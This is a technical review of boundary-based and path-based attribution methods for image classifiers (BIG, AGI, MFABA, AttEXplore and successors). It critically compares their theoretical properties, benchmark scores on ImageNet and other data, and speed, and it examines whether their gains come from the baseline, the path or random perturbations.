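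BIG's boundary search can favour one of two interchangeable features, so its symmetry is less of an advantage in practice than it seems. Wang and colleagues regard symmetry as an advantage of BIG over AGI, whose curved paths can also favour one such feature, as Guided IG's can. Suppose a two-class model has margin min(x, y), so its boundary is where the smaller feature equals zero. The input (1, 1) then has two nearest boundary points, (0, 1) and (1, 0). BIG gives all the credit to x if the search returns (0, 1), and to y if it returns (1, 0). Neither result violates the symmetry axiom, which applies only when the two features are also equal in the baseline.

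AGI can preserve symmetry in many cases. If swapping two features never changes any class probability, and the features have equal values in the input, their gradients are equal wherever the gradients exist. Each step then moves both features by the same amount and gives them the same credit. Symmetry fails when swapping the features can change a rival class's probability but not the original class's, because the path depends on the rival class.

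A failed search weakens all of these guarantees. When Wang and colleagues' search found no crossing for an image, BIG's attributions still satisfied completeness, but they explained the difference between two inputs with the same predicted class.

### Testing BIG with bounding boxes

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the same 1,500 ImageNet photographs they used to measure the gap, all with boxes covering less than 80% of the image. The table gives averages on three of their box measures for a standard 50-layer network and one with ℓ2 adversarial training. "Overlap" is the area shared by the box and the pixels with positive attributions, divided by the area they cover together. "Share inside" is the fraction of all positive attribution that falls inside the box. "Positive share" is the fraction of the attribution inside the box that is positive.

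| Method | Overlap, standard | Share inside, standard | Positive share, standard | Overlap, robust | Share inside, robust | Positive share, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
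| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| IG from black | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

BIG has the highest or joint highest score in every column except one, where SmoothGrad is slightly ahead. Its largest lead on the standard network is 0.87 against 0.58 for AGI and about 0.50 for most others. This lead is the least informative because BIG starts from a nearby boundary crossing, and most pixels move against the gradient between the input and that crossing, so their attributions are positive wherever they are in the image. In a linear model, the positive share would be 1 even for pixels in the background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference point may explain part of this result.

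Overlap has a similar weakness. If the boxes covered half the image, a map with random signs would score about 0.33, close to the scores of most methods. A map that gave every pixel the same positive value would score 0.5 on overlap and 1 on positive share, higher than BIG on both, without locating anything. The share of positive attribution inside the box is a better test because neither map would score above the share of the image that the box covers. On this measure, BIG and SmoothGrad are nearly tied on the standard network, but BIG scores clearly higher on the robust one.

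BSM did no better than the plain gradient on either network. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of the boundary may not capture the relevant features. Another possible reason is that BSM uses the gradient of one class score instead of the margin, and that gradient may not be normal to the boundary at the crossing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Bounding boxes are an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues found many that missed relevant objects or included large areas of background. More fundamentally, a box marks where the object is, which may not be what the network used. If a classifier uses the tree trunk to recognise a koala, a faithful heatmap scores lower for highlighting the trunk outside the box.

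Removing an object from the photograph gives more direct evidence. The network labelled a picture of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". IG from a black baseline gave the white dog substantial positive credit, while BIG gave the most credit to the black dog. When Wang and colleagues removed the black dog, the label changed to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog left the label unchanged. This supports BIG's heatmap, but only for this one picture.

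### Insertion and deletion tests

Pan and colleagues tested AGI on 1,000 ImageNet images with insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better).

| Method | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG from black | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
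| AGI, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

Using more classes raised AGI's insertion score, mostly over the first ten. Its deletion score became slightly worse, and IG had the best deletion score on both networks. Pan and colleagues give little weight to deletion when the scores are this low, because removing a few pixels can fool a network in the same way as an adversarial example. Even on insertion, AGI needed 20 classes to overtake the plain gradient on InceptionV3.

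Two further checks tested whether AGI's heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. Replacing the trained weights with random ones substantially changed the example heatmap, as did randomising the labels. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, gave similar heatmaps for the original and random labels. Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can depend on the model and still credit the wrong features.

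Zhu and colleagues later compared MFABA with the other methods on three networks:

| Method | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.2792 | 0.0445 | 0.1441 | 0.0387 | 0.1018 | 0.0297 |
| IG | 0.3215 | 0.0445 | 0.1467 | 0.0302 | 0.0973 | 0.0249 |
| BIG | 0.4840 | 0.0557 | 0.2911 | 0.0485 | 0.2274 | 0.0390 |
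| AGI | 0.4629 | 0.0590 | 0.3695 | 0.0383 | 0.2910 | 0.0320 |
| MFABA, smooth | 0.5368 | 0.0640 | 0.3211 | 0.0574 | 0.2808 | 0.0424 |
| MFABA, sharp | 0.5407 | 0.0627 | 0.3237 | 0.0566 | 0.2856 | 0.0410 |

MFABA had the best insertion score on Inception-v3, but AGI beat it on ResNet-50, by 0.3695 to 0.3237, and narrowly on VGG16. Both versions of MFABA had the worst deletion scores on all three networks. MFABA led on a third measure, which tracks the network's accuracy as information is restored to the image. The better of its two versions scored 0.5389, 0.4857 and 0.4540 on the three networks, against 0.5178, 0.4772 and 0.4359 for AGI.

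All three boundary-based methods beat IG on insertion here, but this result does not hold in every test. When Martino and Tschiatschek tested six networks on 1,001 ImageNet images, AGI's average insertion score was lower than IG's on every network, and its deletion scores were also worse. On ResNet-50, AGI scored 0.423 on insertion and IG scored 0.481. On VGG-19, their insertion scores were almost equal, at 0.448 and 0.450.

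Martino and Tschiatschek started insertion from a blurred image and ranked pixels by absolute attribution. Pan and colleagues started from a blank image and ranked pixels from highest to lowest attribution. Such details can affect scores more than the choice of method does. On Inception-v3, the plain gradient scored 0.537 in Pan and colleagues' test but only 0.279 in Zhu and colleagues'. The evidence that AGI ranks pixels better than IG therefore depends on the test setup.

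### Speed

MFABA's clearest advantage is its speed. Zhu and colleagues measured how many images each method processed per second on one Nvidia RTX 3090, using the largest batch that fit in the card's memory.

| Images and network | BIG | IG | AGI | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.35 | 24.6 | 0.14 | 137.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 24.3 | 0.15 | 162.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.37 | 6.8 | 0.28 | 51.6 |
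| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.32 | 10.4 | 0.21 | 40.0 |

For ImageNet images on ResNet-50, MFABA was about 8 times as fast as IG, 139 times as fast as BIG and 181 times as fast as AGI. Much of the difference arises because BIG runs several long searches to get close to the nearest boundary and AGI runs one for each sampled class, while MFABA stops at the first crossing it finds. BIG would be much faster with a single short search, but its baseline would then usually be further from the input. The figures also depend on the software, since Pan and colleagues reported less than one second per image for AGI on an older GPU when its searches ran in parallel.

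### Related methods

The changes that a search makes can serve as an attribution. Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, run PGD, keep the pixels that it changes most, and highlight the image segments where those pixels are densest. To test whether these pixels matter, they repeated the attack on selected pixels only. A network's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 7% when they attacked the 30% of pixels with the most extreme changes, but was still 88% when they attacked the other 70%. This shows that the heavily changed pixels are effective targets for an attack, though not that they account for the original prediction.

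Negative flux aggregation (NeFLAG) computes attributions without a path or a fixed baseline. In *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) look for points around the input where the class output is lower. They multiply the gradient at each point by the difference between the input and the point, and add up the results. The theory places these points on a small sphere, but the algorithm uses signed steps, which lead to the corners of a cube instead.

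NeFLAG never checks whether the predicted class has changed, so it does not strictly explore boundaries, although its steps may often cross one. On 5,000 ImageNet images with InceptionV3, NeFLAG with a single point scored 0.544 on insertion and 0.048 on deletion, both better than AGI's 0.480 and 0.059. With 20 points, its insertion score rose to 0.625, but its deletion score worsened to 0.068. Li and colleagues found similar patterns on two other networks. Their results suggest that a method can match AGI's scores without searching until it reaches another class.

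FRInGe, a method by Martino and Tschiatschek, chooses its reference using the network's predictions. It changes the image until the class probabilities are as close to equal as possible, and integrates gradients along the path. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the target could instead be a tie between two chosen classes, which would put the reference on the decision boundary between them. On ResNet-50, FRInGe had an insertion score of 0.581, against 0.481 for IG and 0.423 for AGI, but a method that gradually blurs the image did better, at 0.621. The test also used blurred images, which may have favoured that method.

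Other successors change the search. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) describes Iterative Search Attribution, which adds scaling parameters to the repeated steps. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) criticises AGI for depending heavily on the quality of its adversarial examples and BIG for using a straight path. It proposes a more local search. According to *ABE* (2025), AGI's searches focus on a single model's boundary, and MFABA's basic iterative search limits the range and variety of the paths it explores. A later method, AttEXplore, therefore looks for crossings that also change other models' predictions.

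## Is attribution the same process as finding transferable adversarial examples?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), most of whom had also worked on MFABA, argue in *AttEXplore* that boundary exploration for attribution is "consistent" with making transferable adversarial examples, which change the answers of several models. They mean that the same search procedure should work both for fooling unknown models and for explaining a known one.

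### The argument

Attackers often can't see the parameters of the model they want to fool, so they build an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. A search that follows the substitute's gradients too closely can overfit to details of the substitute's decision boundary that the target doesn't share. Transferable attacks reduce overfitting by varying the search, for instance by resizing or shifting the image at random before computing each gradient.

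Zhu and colleagues apply this reasoning to attribution:

1. Training images usually lie far from the decision boundary, so training fixes the boundary's position only loosely. A short crossing may depend on accidental details of one model.
2. An example that crosses several models' boundaries depends less on such details. They therefore regard the boundary it finds as more accurate.
3. Exploring other models would mean changing the parameters, but an attribution has to explain the parameters that the model actually has. Changing the input can stand in for changing the parameters.
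4. An attribution method can therefore use a transferable attack as its search and add up the gradients along the way.

They call this approach model parameter exploration. They also have a practical objection to AGI, which is that its targeted searches may pass through several unrelated classes before reaching the target and accumulate attribution along the way.

Step 2 is open to doubt. A network's decision boundary includes places where its answers change for accidental reasons. A boundary that many models share may be closer to the true division between the classes, but an explanation of one network's decision also has to account for that network's peculiarities.

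Suppose the model to be explained has the margin x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ measures how much an image looks like a koala and x₂ measures the tree trunk behind it. Several other models have the margin x₁, which doesn't depend on the trunk. From the input (1, 1), the nearest point on the first model's boundary is (0.6, −0.2), and moving there changes the trunk three times as much as the animal. The other models still classify this point as a koala. The nearest point that lies on every model's boundary is (0, 0), which changes both features equally. This transferable example is more stable, but it understates how much the first model relies on the trunk.

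### Changing inputs instead of weights

For step 3, Zhu and colleagues use the linear model y = w·x with weights w = (1, 2) and input x = (3, 4). The output is 3 + 8 = 11. Setting either the first weight or the first feature to zero lowers the output to 8. The two changes are interchangeable because each weight multiplies exactly one feature.

Removing the first weight or the first feature gives the same output, but removing the weight changes the gradient with respect to the input to (0, 2), while removing the feature leaves it at (1, 2). This matters because the attribution method adds up gradients, not outputs. The outputs match exactly only when the score is linear, and a linear score has the same gradient at every input, so exploring other inputs adds no information in that case.

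In a deep network, each feature usually feeds many units, whose outputs feed further layers. Consider

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (4, 3), the output is 7 + 1 = 8. Setting x₁ to zero gives 3. Setting a single weight to zero gives 1, 4, 5, 7 or 11, so to get 3 we have to set both weights that multiply x₁ to zero.

A better argument for step 3 than the linear example comes from how AttEXplore changes the image. It adds noise and applies a random linear map. A network's first layer is normally linear too, so different weights and biases in that layer could have the same effect as both changes. Each altered copy therefore gives exactly the output that the original image would give in a network with a different first layer. In this sense, the search does explore a family of related models.

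But this family is narrow because its later layers never change, whereas separately trained networks differ in every layer. AttEXplore also takes the gradient with respect to the altered copy instead of the original image, so the mismatch from the linear example remains.

The strongest reply to the worry about shared features is that AttEXplore takes all its gradients from the network it explains and never runs another model. A feature that this network ignores therefore gets no credit, however many other models use it. Looking for a shared boundary can still shift credit between features that the network uses. In the koala example, integrated gradients (IG) from the shared point (0, 0) gives the trunk 75% of the credit, compared with 90% from the model's own nearest crossing.

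### How AttEXplore works

AttEXplore uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine texture. The inverse transform (IDCT) turns the waves back into pixels. Starting from the original image, the method repeats these steps 10 times:

1. Make N = 20 altered copies of the current image x. Each copy is xₖ = IDCT(DCT(x + noise) × mask), where the mask multiplies every wave by a random factor centred on 1.
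2. Compute the gradient of the training loss for the original class at each copy, and average the 20 gradients to get g.
3. Move the image by Δx = η · sign(g), where η is the step size.
4. Add Δxᵢ · gᵢ to the credit of each feature i.

The recipe for the copies comes from the spectrum simulation attack, which Long and colleagues designed to make adversarial examples transfer better.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same average gradient, so the credit pixel i receives in each step is η · sign(gᵢ) · gᵢ = η|gᵢ|. By these formulas, AttEXplore's attributions are sums of absolute gradients, so they are never negative and cannot show evidence against a class. Within a step, every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount, so the displacement doesn't rank those pixels.

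The search also takes a fixed number of steps, whether or not the predicted class changes. AttEXplore therefore doesn't strictly explore a boundary, although ten steps will often cross one.

The claim of procedural consistency holds for AttEXplore by construction, since the same gradient both moves the image and assigns the credit. But an attack succeeds if other models misclassify the final image, whereas an attribution succeeds if the accumulated credit describes the model being explained, so a procedure can do well at one task and badly at the other. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues) reports that existing attacks based on IG have limited transferability when they use the method unchanged from interpretability research.

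Zhu and colleagues argue that AttEXplore satisfies sensitivity and that its attributions add up to the rise in the loss. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a successor to the method, shows that the attributions add up to this rise only approximately, because the derivation treats the average gradient over the copies as if it were the gradient at the current image. Suppose the loss is ReLU(x − 1) and a step moves x from 0.90 to 0.95, so the loss stays at zero. If half of the copies land above 1, the average gradient is 0.5 and the feature gets an attribution of 0.025, even though the loss has not changed. Yavari and colleagues also point out that even an exact sum would not establish sensitivity, because the image at the end of the search usually differs from the original in many features, not just one.

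### Results on ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues tested AttEXplore on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows some of their insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better).

| Method | Insertion, Inception-v3 | Deletion, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.4496 | 0.1084 | 0.2541 | 0.0942 | 0.3169 | 0.0841 |
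| Saliency map | 0.3974 | 0.0422 | 0.2560 | 0.0480 | 0.2089 | 0.0323 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.3010 | 0.0230 | 0.2357 | 0.0202 | 0.1423 | 0.0150 |
| IG | 0.2268 | 0.0284 | 0.1136 | 0.0247 | 0.0701 | 0.0173 |
| BIG | 0.3563 | 0.0379 | 0.2272 | 0.0415 | 0.1762 | 0.0303 |
| AGI | 0.4243 | 0.0439 | 0.3796 | 0.0465 | 0.2585 | 0.0319 |
| AttEXplore | 0.4732 | 0.0297 | 0.4197 | 0.0293 | 0.3186 | 0.0226 |

AttEXplore had the best insertion score on every network, though on VGG-16 it led Grad-CAM by only 0.0017. It also beat AGI on both insertion and deletion. SmoothGrad and IG both had better deletion scores than AttEXplore on all three networks.

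The plain saliency map beat BIG on insertion for all three networks, even though BIG runs a long search for the nearest boundary. This is evidence against the idea that searching for a boundary is enough to improve the ranking of pixels.

On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, AttEXplore scored 0.470 on insertion, SmoothGrad 0.428 and AGI 0.425. Zhu and colleagues also measured infidelity, the error in using attributions to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. They conclude that AttEXplore is the most faithful method, but the infidelity results support this on only two of the three convolutional networks. On VGG-16, its infidelity was 0.600, compared with 0.498 for BIG and 0.499 for the saliency map. On Inception-v3, it was only slightly better than AGI, at 3.728 against 3.839. When Martino and Tschiatschek measured infidelity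 with confidence intervals, the intervals of many methods overlapped, so small differences like this one may not mean much.

### Where the improvement comes from

Zhu and colleagues also ran AttEXplore without an attack, with PGD as the search, and with fewer steps or copies. These versions, whose insertion scores are in the table, help separate the effect of the path from that of the random copies. The last three rows use less pixel noise than the main experiment, so the full version scores slightly lower here.

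| Version | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.396 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| PGD as the search | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.226 |
| 1 step, 20 copies | 0.424 | 0.347 | 0.265 |
| 10 steps, 1 copy | 0.454 | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| 10 steps, 20 copies | 0.464 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The version without an attack scored almost the same as the saliency map in the previous table. Replacing the random copies with PGD helped only a little, so following a path towards the boundary does not explain most of the improvement.

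The one-step version is especially informative because it has no path. It computes 20 gradients around the original image, averages them and takes absolute values, much as SmoothGrad could with a different kind of noise. This version alone accounts for 40% to 62% of the gain over the version without an attack, depending on the network. It nearly matches AGI on Inception-v3 and slightly beats it on VGG-16.

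Ten steps with a single copy each achieve more than 80% of the gain on every network, using 10 gradients instead of 200. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the random changes to the image, which help most when the image also moves between them. The amount of pixel noise hardly matters. Reducing it from 48 brightness levels (out of 255) to 1 lowered the insertion score on Inception-v3 from 0.473 to only 0.459, so most of the benefit probably comes from the random frequency mask.

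Kavak and Wachinger found something similar for other methods, which use generative models to build curved paths for IG. The curved paths gave no consistent benefit, and averaging IG over random Gaussian baselines performed best overall. They recommend testing each component separately against simple random controls. For AttEXplore, a suitable control would be SmoothGrad with absolute values and the same frequency mask.

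### AttEXplore++ and other attacks

If transferability improves attribution, then attacks that transfer better should give better heatmaps. A follow-up from December 2024, *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, tests this by replacing AttEXplore's search with nine other attacks on five networks. The table gives insertion scores for the original and seven of the replacements. The last two networks are vision transformers.

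| Search | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AttEXplore | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.303 | 0.588 | 0.472 |
| PGD | 0.407 | 0.302 | 0.242 | 0.540 | 0.367 |
| MIM (adds momentum) | 0.419 | 0.286 | 0.224 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| DIM (resizes at random) | 0.432 | 0.327 | 0.242 | 0.396 | 0.360 |
| TIM (shifts the image) | 0.437 | 0.351 | 0.274 | 0.412 | 0.387 |
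| SI-NIM (rescales pixel values) | 0.460 | 0.340 | 0.276 | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| MIG (uses integrated gradients) | 0.534 | 0.435 | 0.349 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| GRA (compares gradients of noisy neighbours) | 0.497 | 0.438 | 0.326 | 0.636 | 0.410 |

AttEXplore++ uses the best search for each network, which was MIG on Inception-v3, VGG16 and ViT-B/16, and GRA on ResNet-50 and MaxViT-T. This raised the average insertion score from 0.447 to 0.491, but the deletion score got worse on all five networks. On MaxViT-T, plain SmoothGrad still did better on both scores, with an insertion score of 0.643 against 0.637.

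The paper credits the gains to stronger transferability, but the table only partly supports this. MIG and GRA were the only replacements that beat the original on any network, and each did worse than the original on one of the transformers. On MaxViT-T, PGD did better than every attack designed for transfer except GRA. MIG also computes IG at every step, so its success may come from IG rather than from how well its examples transfer.

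The experiments compare attacks by name, but an attack's reputation only roughly indicates how often its examples fool other networks. Measuring that rate for every search and checking whether it predicts heatmap quality would be more convincing.

The average insertion and deletion scores of most versions hardly changed across three random seeds. This makes the comparison between methods more trustworthy, but an average over 1,000 images can stay the same while individual heatmaps change. Someone explaining a single photograph would need to compare its heatmaps across seeds.

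### Published scores that disagree

The same methods have received very different scores in these papers. The table compares published insertion scores for Inception-v3 on ImageNet images.

| Method | Zhu and colleagues (MFABA) | Zhu and colleagues (AttEXplore) | AttEXplore++ follow-up | Yavari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.279 | 0.397 | 0.198 | – |
| IG | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.199 |
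| BIG | 0.484 | 0.356 | 0.357 | – |
| AGI | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.423 | 0.384 |
| MFABA (best version) | 0.541 | – | 0.396 | – |
| AttEXplore | – | 0.473 | 0.461 | 0.532 |

BIG scores higher than AGI in the MFABA paper (0.4840 to 0.4629) but lower in the AttEXplore paper (0.3563 to 0.4243). MFABA ranks first in its own paper but below AGI in the follow-up. The saliency map scores higher than BIG in the AttEXplore paper but little more than half as high as BIG in the other two. Different research groups can't explain these changes, because several people worked on all three papers.

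The saliency map's score on Inception-v3 halved between the AttEXplore paper and the follow-up, while its score on ViT-B/16 stayed at 0.373. One possible reason is a change in how the program handled gradient signs. Ranking pixels by signed gradient puts a pixel with a large negative gradient last, while ranking them by absolute value puts it near the front.

Deletion scores, where lower is better, also conflict between papers. On Inception-v3, the AttEXplore paper reports 0.028 for IG and 0.044 for AGI, while Yavari and colleagues report 0.165 for IG and 0.117 for AGI.

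They list several test details that researchers have not standardised: the sample of images, the number of pixels changed at each step, the replacement image and the preprocessing. Changing the replacement alone can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier four-pixel example. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and qualitative examples that rankings of attribution methods by insertion and deletion depend strongly on what fills the missing pixels. Comparisons within one table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between tables, but even they apply only to that test's settings.

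### Independent tests and successors

AttEXplore's lead over AGI has held up in one independent test. Yavari and colleagues reimplemented AttEXplore from its published equations and ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of five networks. It beat AGI on insertion on all five, by margins from 0.031 on VGG-16 to 0.148 on Inception-v3, but AGI had better deletion scores on ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

Yavari and colleagues also measured how much of AttEXplore's attribution fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The share was between 58% and 77%, compared with 49% for a random heatmap. AttEXplore therefore tends to find the object, though they did not run AGI on this test. They found AttEXplore 3.7 times as fast as AGI, a smaller advantage than the 54 times that Zhu and colleagues measured in the original paper.

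Their own method, FAMPE, changes one part of AttEXplore. It splits each image into low and high frequencies, applies separate random masks, and multiplies the low frequencies by α and the high ones by 1 − α. With the best α for each network, the average insertion score rose from 0.403 to 0.425. With the split turned off, the scores matched AttEXplore's to within 0.003, so the improvement comes from the split, not from other differences in the code. They chose α on the test images, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would on new images.

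The best value of α was 0.1 for MaxViT-T and 0.4 for Inception-v3, values that favour high frequencies, but 0.7 or 0.8 for the other three networks, which favours low ones. The images were the same, so the difference comes from the networks. If the most useful changes depend on the network, looking for changes that work on every network may be the wrong aim for attribution.

Yavari and colleagues also chose α separately for each image by running a short version of the insertion test. Insertion scores rose on all five networks, to an average of 0.460, but localisation improved in only three of ten comparisons with the fixed α and got worse in one. They warn that tuning a method on insertion can raise its insertion score without improving the heatmap's localisation, and they recommend a separate check.

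Other successors keep the link with transferable attacks. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a journal extension of AttEXplore that again changes how the search computes its gradients. *ABE*, a software framework with 17 attribution methods, describes AttEXplore's explanations as consistent across different models. Insertion and deletion scores can't show this when they are computed on the same network that produced the heatmap. A direct test would compare several networks' heatmaps for the same image, or delete the pixels that one network's heatmap ranks highest and check whether the other networks' predictions change. Even then, close agreement would count in the method's favor only if the networks relied on the same features.

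## Starting point or path: which one changes the credit

The boundary-based methods BIG, AGI, MFABA and AttEXplore all replace the black baseline usually used in integrated gradients (IG), and the last three also replace its straight path. A better score from one of those three doesn't show which change was responsible. In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger proposed a way to separate the effects of the two changes and applied it to methods that take their baselines and paths from image generators.

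### What each choice can change

Kavak and Wachinger write any path from a baseline b to an input x as a straight line plus a deviation ξ:

γ(t) = (1 − t)b + tx + ξ(t), where t goes from 0 to 1 and ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0

IG and BIG have no deviation, while AGI and MFABA usually have one because their searches can curve. AttEXplore doesn't quite fit the scheme because it takes gradients at altered copies of the image instead of at points on the path.

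The baseline b determines the total to be explained, which is the output at x minus the output at b. Changing the path between b and x doesn't change this total, so if one feature gains credit, the others must lose the same amount overall. In the earlier corner model, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) gives a total of 1.5, but x₁ gets 1.33 of it along the straight line, 1 if it changes first and 1.5 if it changes last.

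Changing the path from the baseline b to the input x changes a feature's credit only if features interact. In an additive model, f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, the slope for each feature depends on that feature alone, so feature i gets gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ) along every path, and only a different baseline can change its credit.

The baseline can also change each feature's share of the total. The three boundary baselines compared earlier for the corner model all gave a total of 1.5, but one assigned all of it to x₁ and another all of it to x₂.

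### Straightening learned paths

Some image generators turn random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. Running the steps backwards from a photograph produces a noise image, which can serve as the baseline, and the images in between form the path. One such method justifies its paths with optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Kavak and Wachinger point out that if the cost is squared distance, the optimal routes are straight lines. With that cost, a version of the method that solved the transport problem exactly would be ordinary IG with the noise image as its baseline.

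Their experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 pictures of pets and 1,020 pictures of flowers, with a convolutional network and a vision transformer for each collection. They compared 15 methods on nine measures. Five test whether attributions predict changes in the network's output, three test whether high attributions fall on the object, and one tests whether the heatmap changes when it explains a different class.

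The experiment removed one component at a time to measure what the generators contributed. The table gives average scores over the six combinations of image collection and network. "Gaussian" baselines are images of random noise, with each value drawn from a normal distribution and clipped to the pixel range.

| Baseline | Path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
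| Black | straight | 0.2636 | 0.2769 |
| From the flow generator | learned | 0.1364 | 0.3351 |
| From the flow generator | straight | 0.1370 | 0.3328 |
| From the flow generator, swapped between images | straight | 0.1253 | 0.3415 |
| From the diffusion generator | learned | 0.1555 | 0.3203 |
| From the diffusion generator | straight | 0.1367 | 0.3335 |
| From the diffusion generator, swapped between images | straight | 0.1265 | 0.3424 |
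| One Gaussian | straight | 0.1269 | 0.3474 |
| One Gaussian | average of 16 random paths | 0.0989 | 0.4174 |
| 16 Gaussians | straight, averaged | 0.0901 | 0.4578 |

Straightening the diffusion generator's paths gave significantly better results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse results in 3. For the flow generator, straight paths were better in 10 comparisons and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the other 25. Using another photograph's noise image as the baseline improved the deletion score in all 12 settings, so pairing each photograph with its own noise image didn't help either.

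Averaging over straight lines from 16 Gaussian baselines ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. It needs about 1,600 gradients per image, 16 times as many as a single line. But even one Gaussian baseline gave less than half the deletion score of the black baseline with the same number of steps.

The deletion and insertion tests may favour Gaussian baselines. Both tests fill missing pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to the mid-grey at the centre of the noise. As the earlier four-pixel example showed, an attribution has an advantage when it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. But this can't explain the whole result, because the Gaussian baselines also did better on a measure that doesn't replace any pixels. The pixel with the highest attribution fell on the object in 85% of images for the 16 Gaussian baselines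 and 71% for the black one.

### Evidence that the path can matter

Kavak and Wachinger's results on path design are mixed, although they call it overrated. In one version, each pixel moved from a single Gaussian baseline to its final value at its own random pace. Averaging nine such paths of 11 steps each, which took about as many gradients as one straight line of 100 steps, improved deletion from 0.127 to 0.114 and insertion from 0.347 to 0.398 but did worse on the other seven measures.

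Spectral IG is stronger evidence because it keeps the black baseline and changes only the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between the photograph and the black image into simple patterns. The path starts with the patterns that account for most of the difference, so broad shapes usually appear before fine texture. On ImageNet, Spectral IG raised the insertion score from IG's 0.256 to 0.380 on ResNet-18 and from 0.307 to 0.426 on Inception-v3, and it improved the deletion score on both. It took about 16% longer to compute than IG. The benefit may be specific to images, since a small test on text found no advantage over IG.

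Both results fit the decomposition, which limits the effect a path can have but still allows the path to matter. The learned paths may just have been poor.

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (April 2026), Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the straight line and changing the baseline. They average IG over random baselines on the line from the original baseline to the input. They prove that, when the baselines are drawn uniformly, this average equals a single integral in which the gradient at position t has weight t. The attributions then add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line.

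For gradients with independent random noise, this cuts the variance of the attributions to a third, and tests on three small functions confirm it. But if the underlying gradient is constant, this also halves the attributions, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to them. The smaller variance is therefore weak evidence of a more reliable ranking.

### Applying the test to boundary searches

BIG, AGI, MFABA and AttEXplore were not among the 15 methods, so applying these results to them is an inference. It may not hold, because the generators that Kavak and Wachinger tested worked independently of the classifier, while a boundary search follows the classifier's gradients and may find more useful paths.

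BIG differs from black-baseline IG in little besides the baseline, so published comparisons of the two already isolate the baseline's effect. In the earlier tests of MFABA and AttEXplore, BIG beat IG on insertion but not on deletion.

*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) contains the closest existing test for methods that also follow the search route. Its method starts at the image and changes it until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a reference image from another class. It then uses the end point as the baseline and the route there as the path. The paper tests the baseline and the path separately on wafer maps, which show where chips on a silicon wafer have failed. Experts had marked the defects, and the second column measures how well the attributions separate the marked pixels from the rest, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

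| Baseline and path | Match with marked defects | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Training images, straight | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| End of the search, straight | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| End of the search, search route | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

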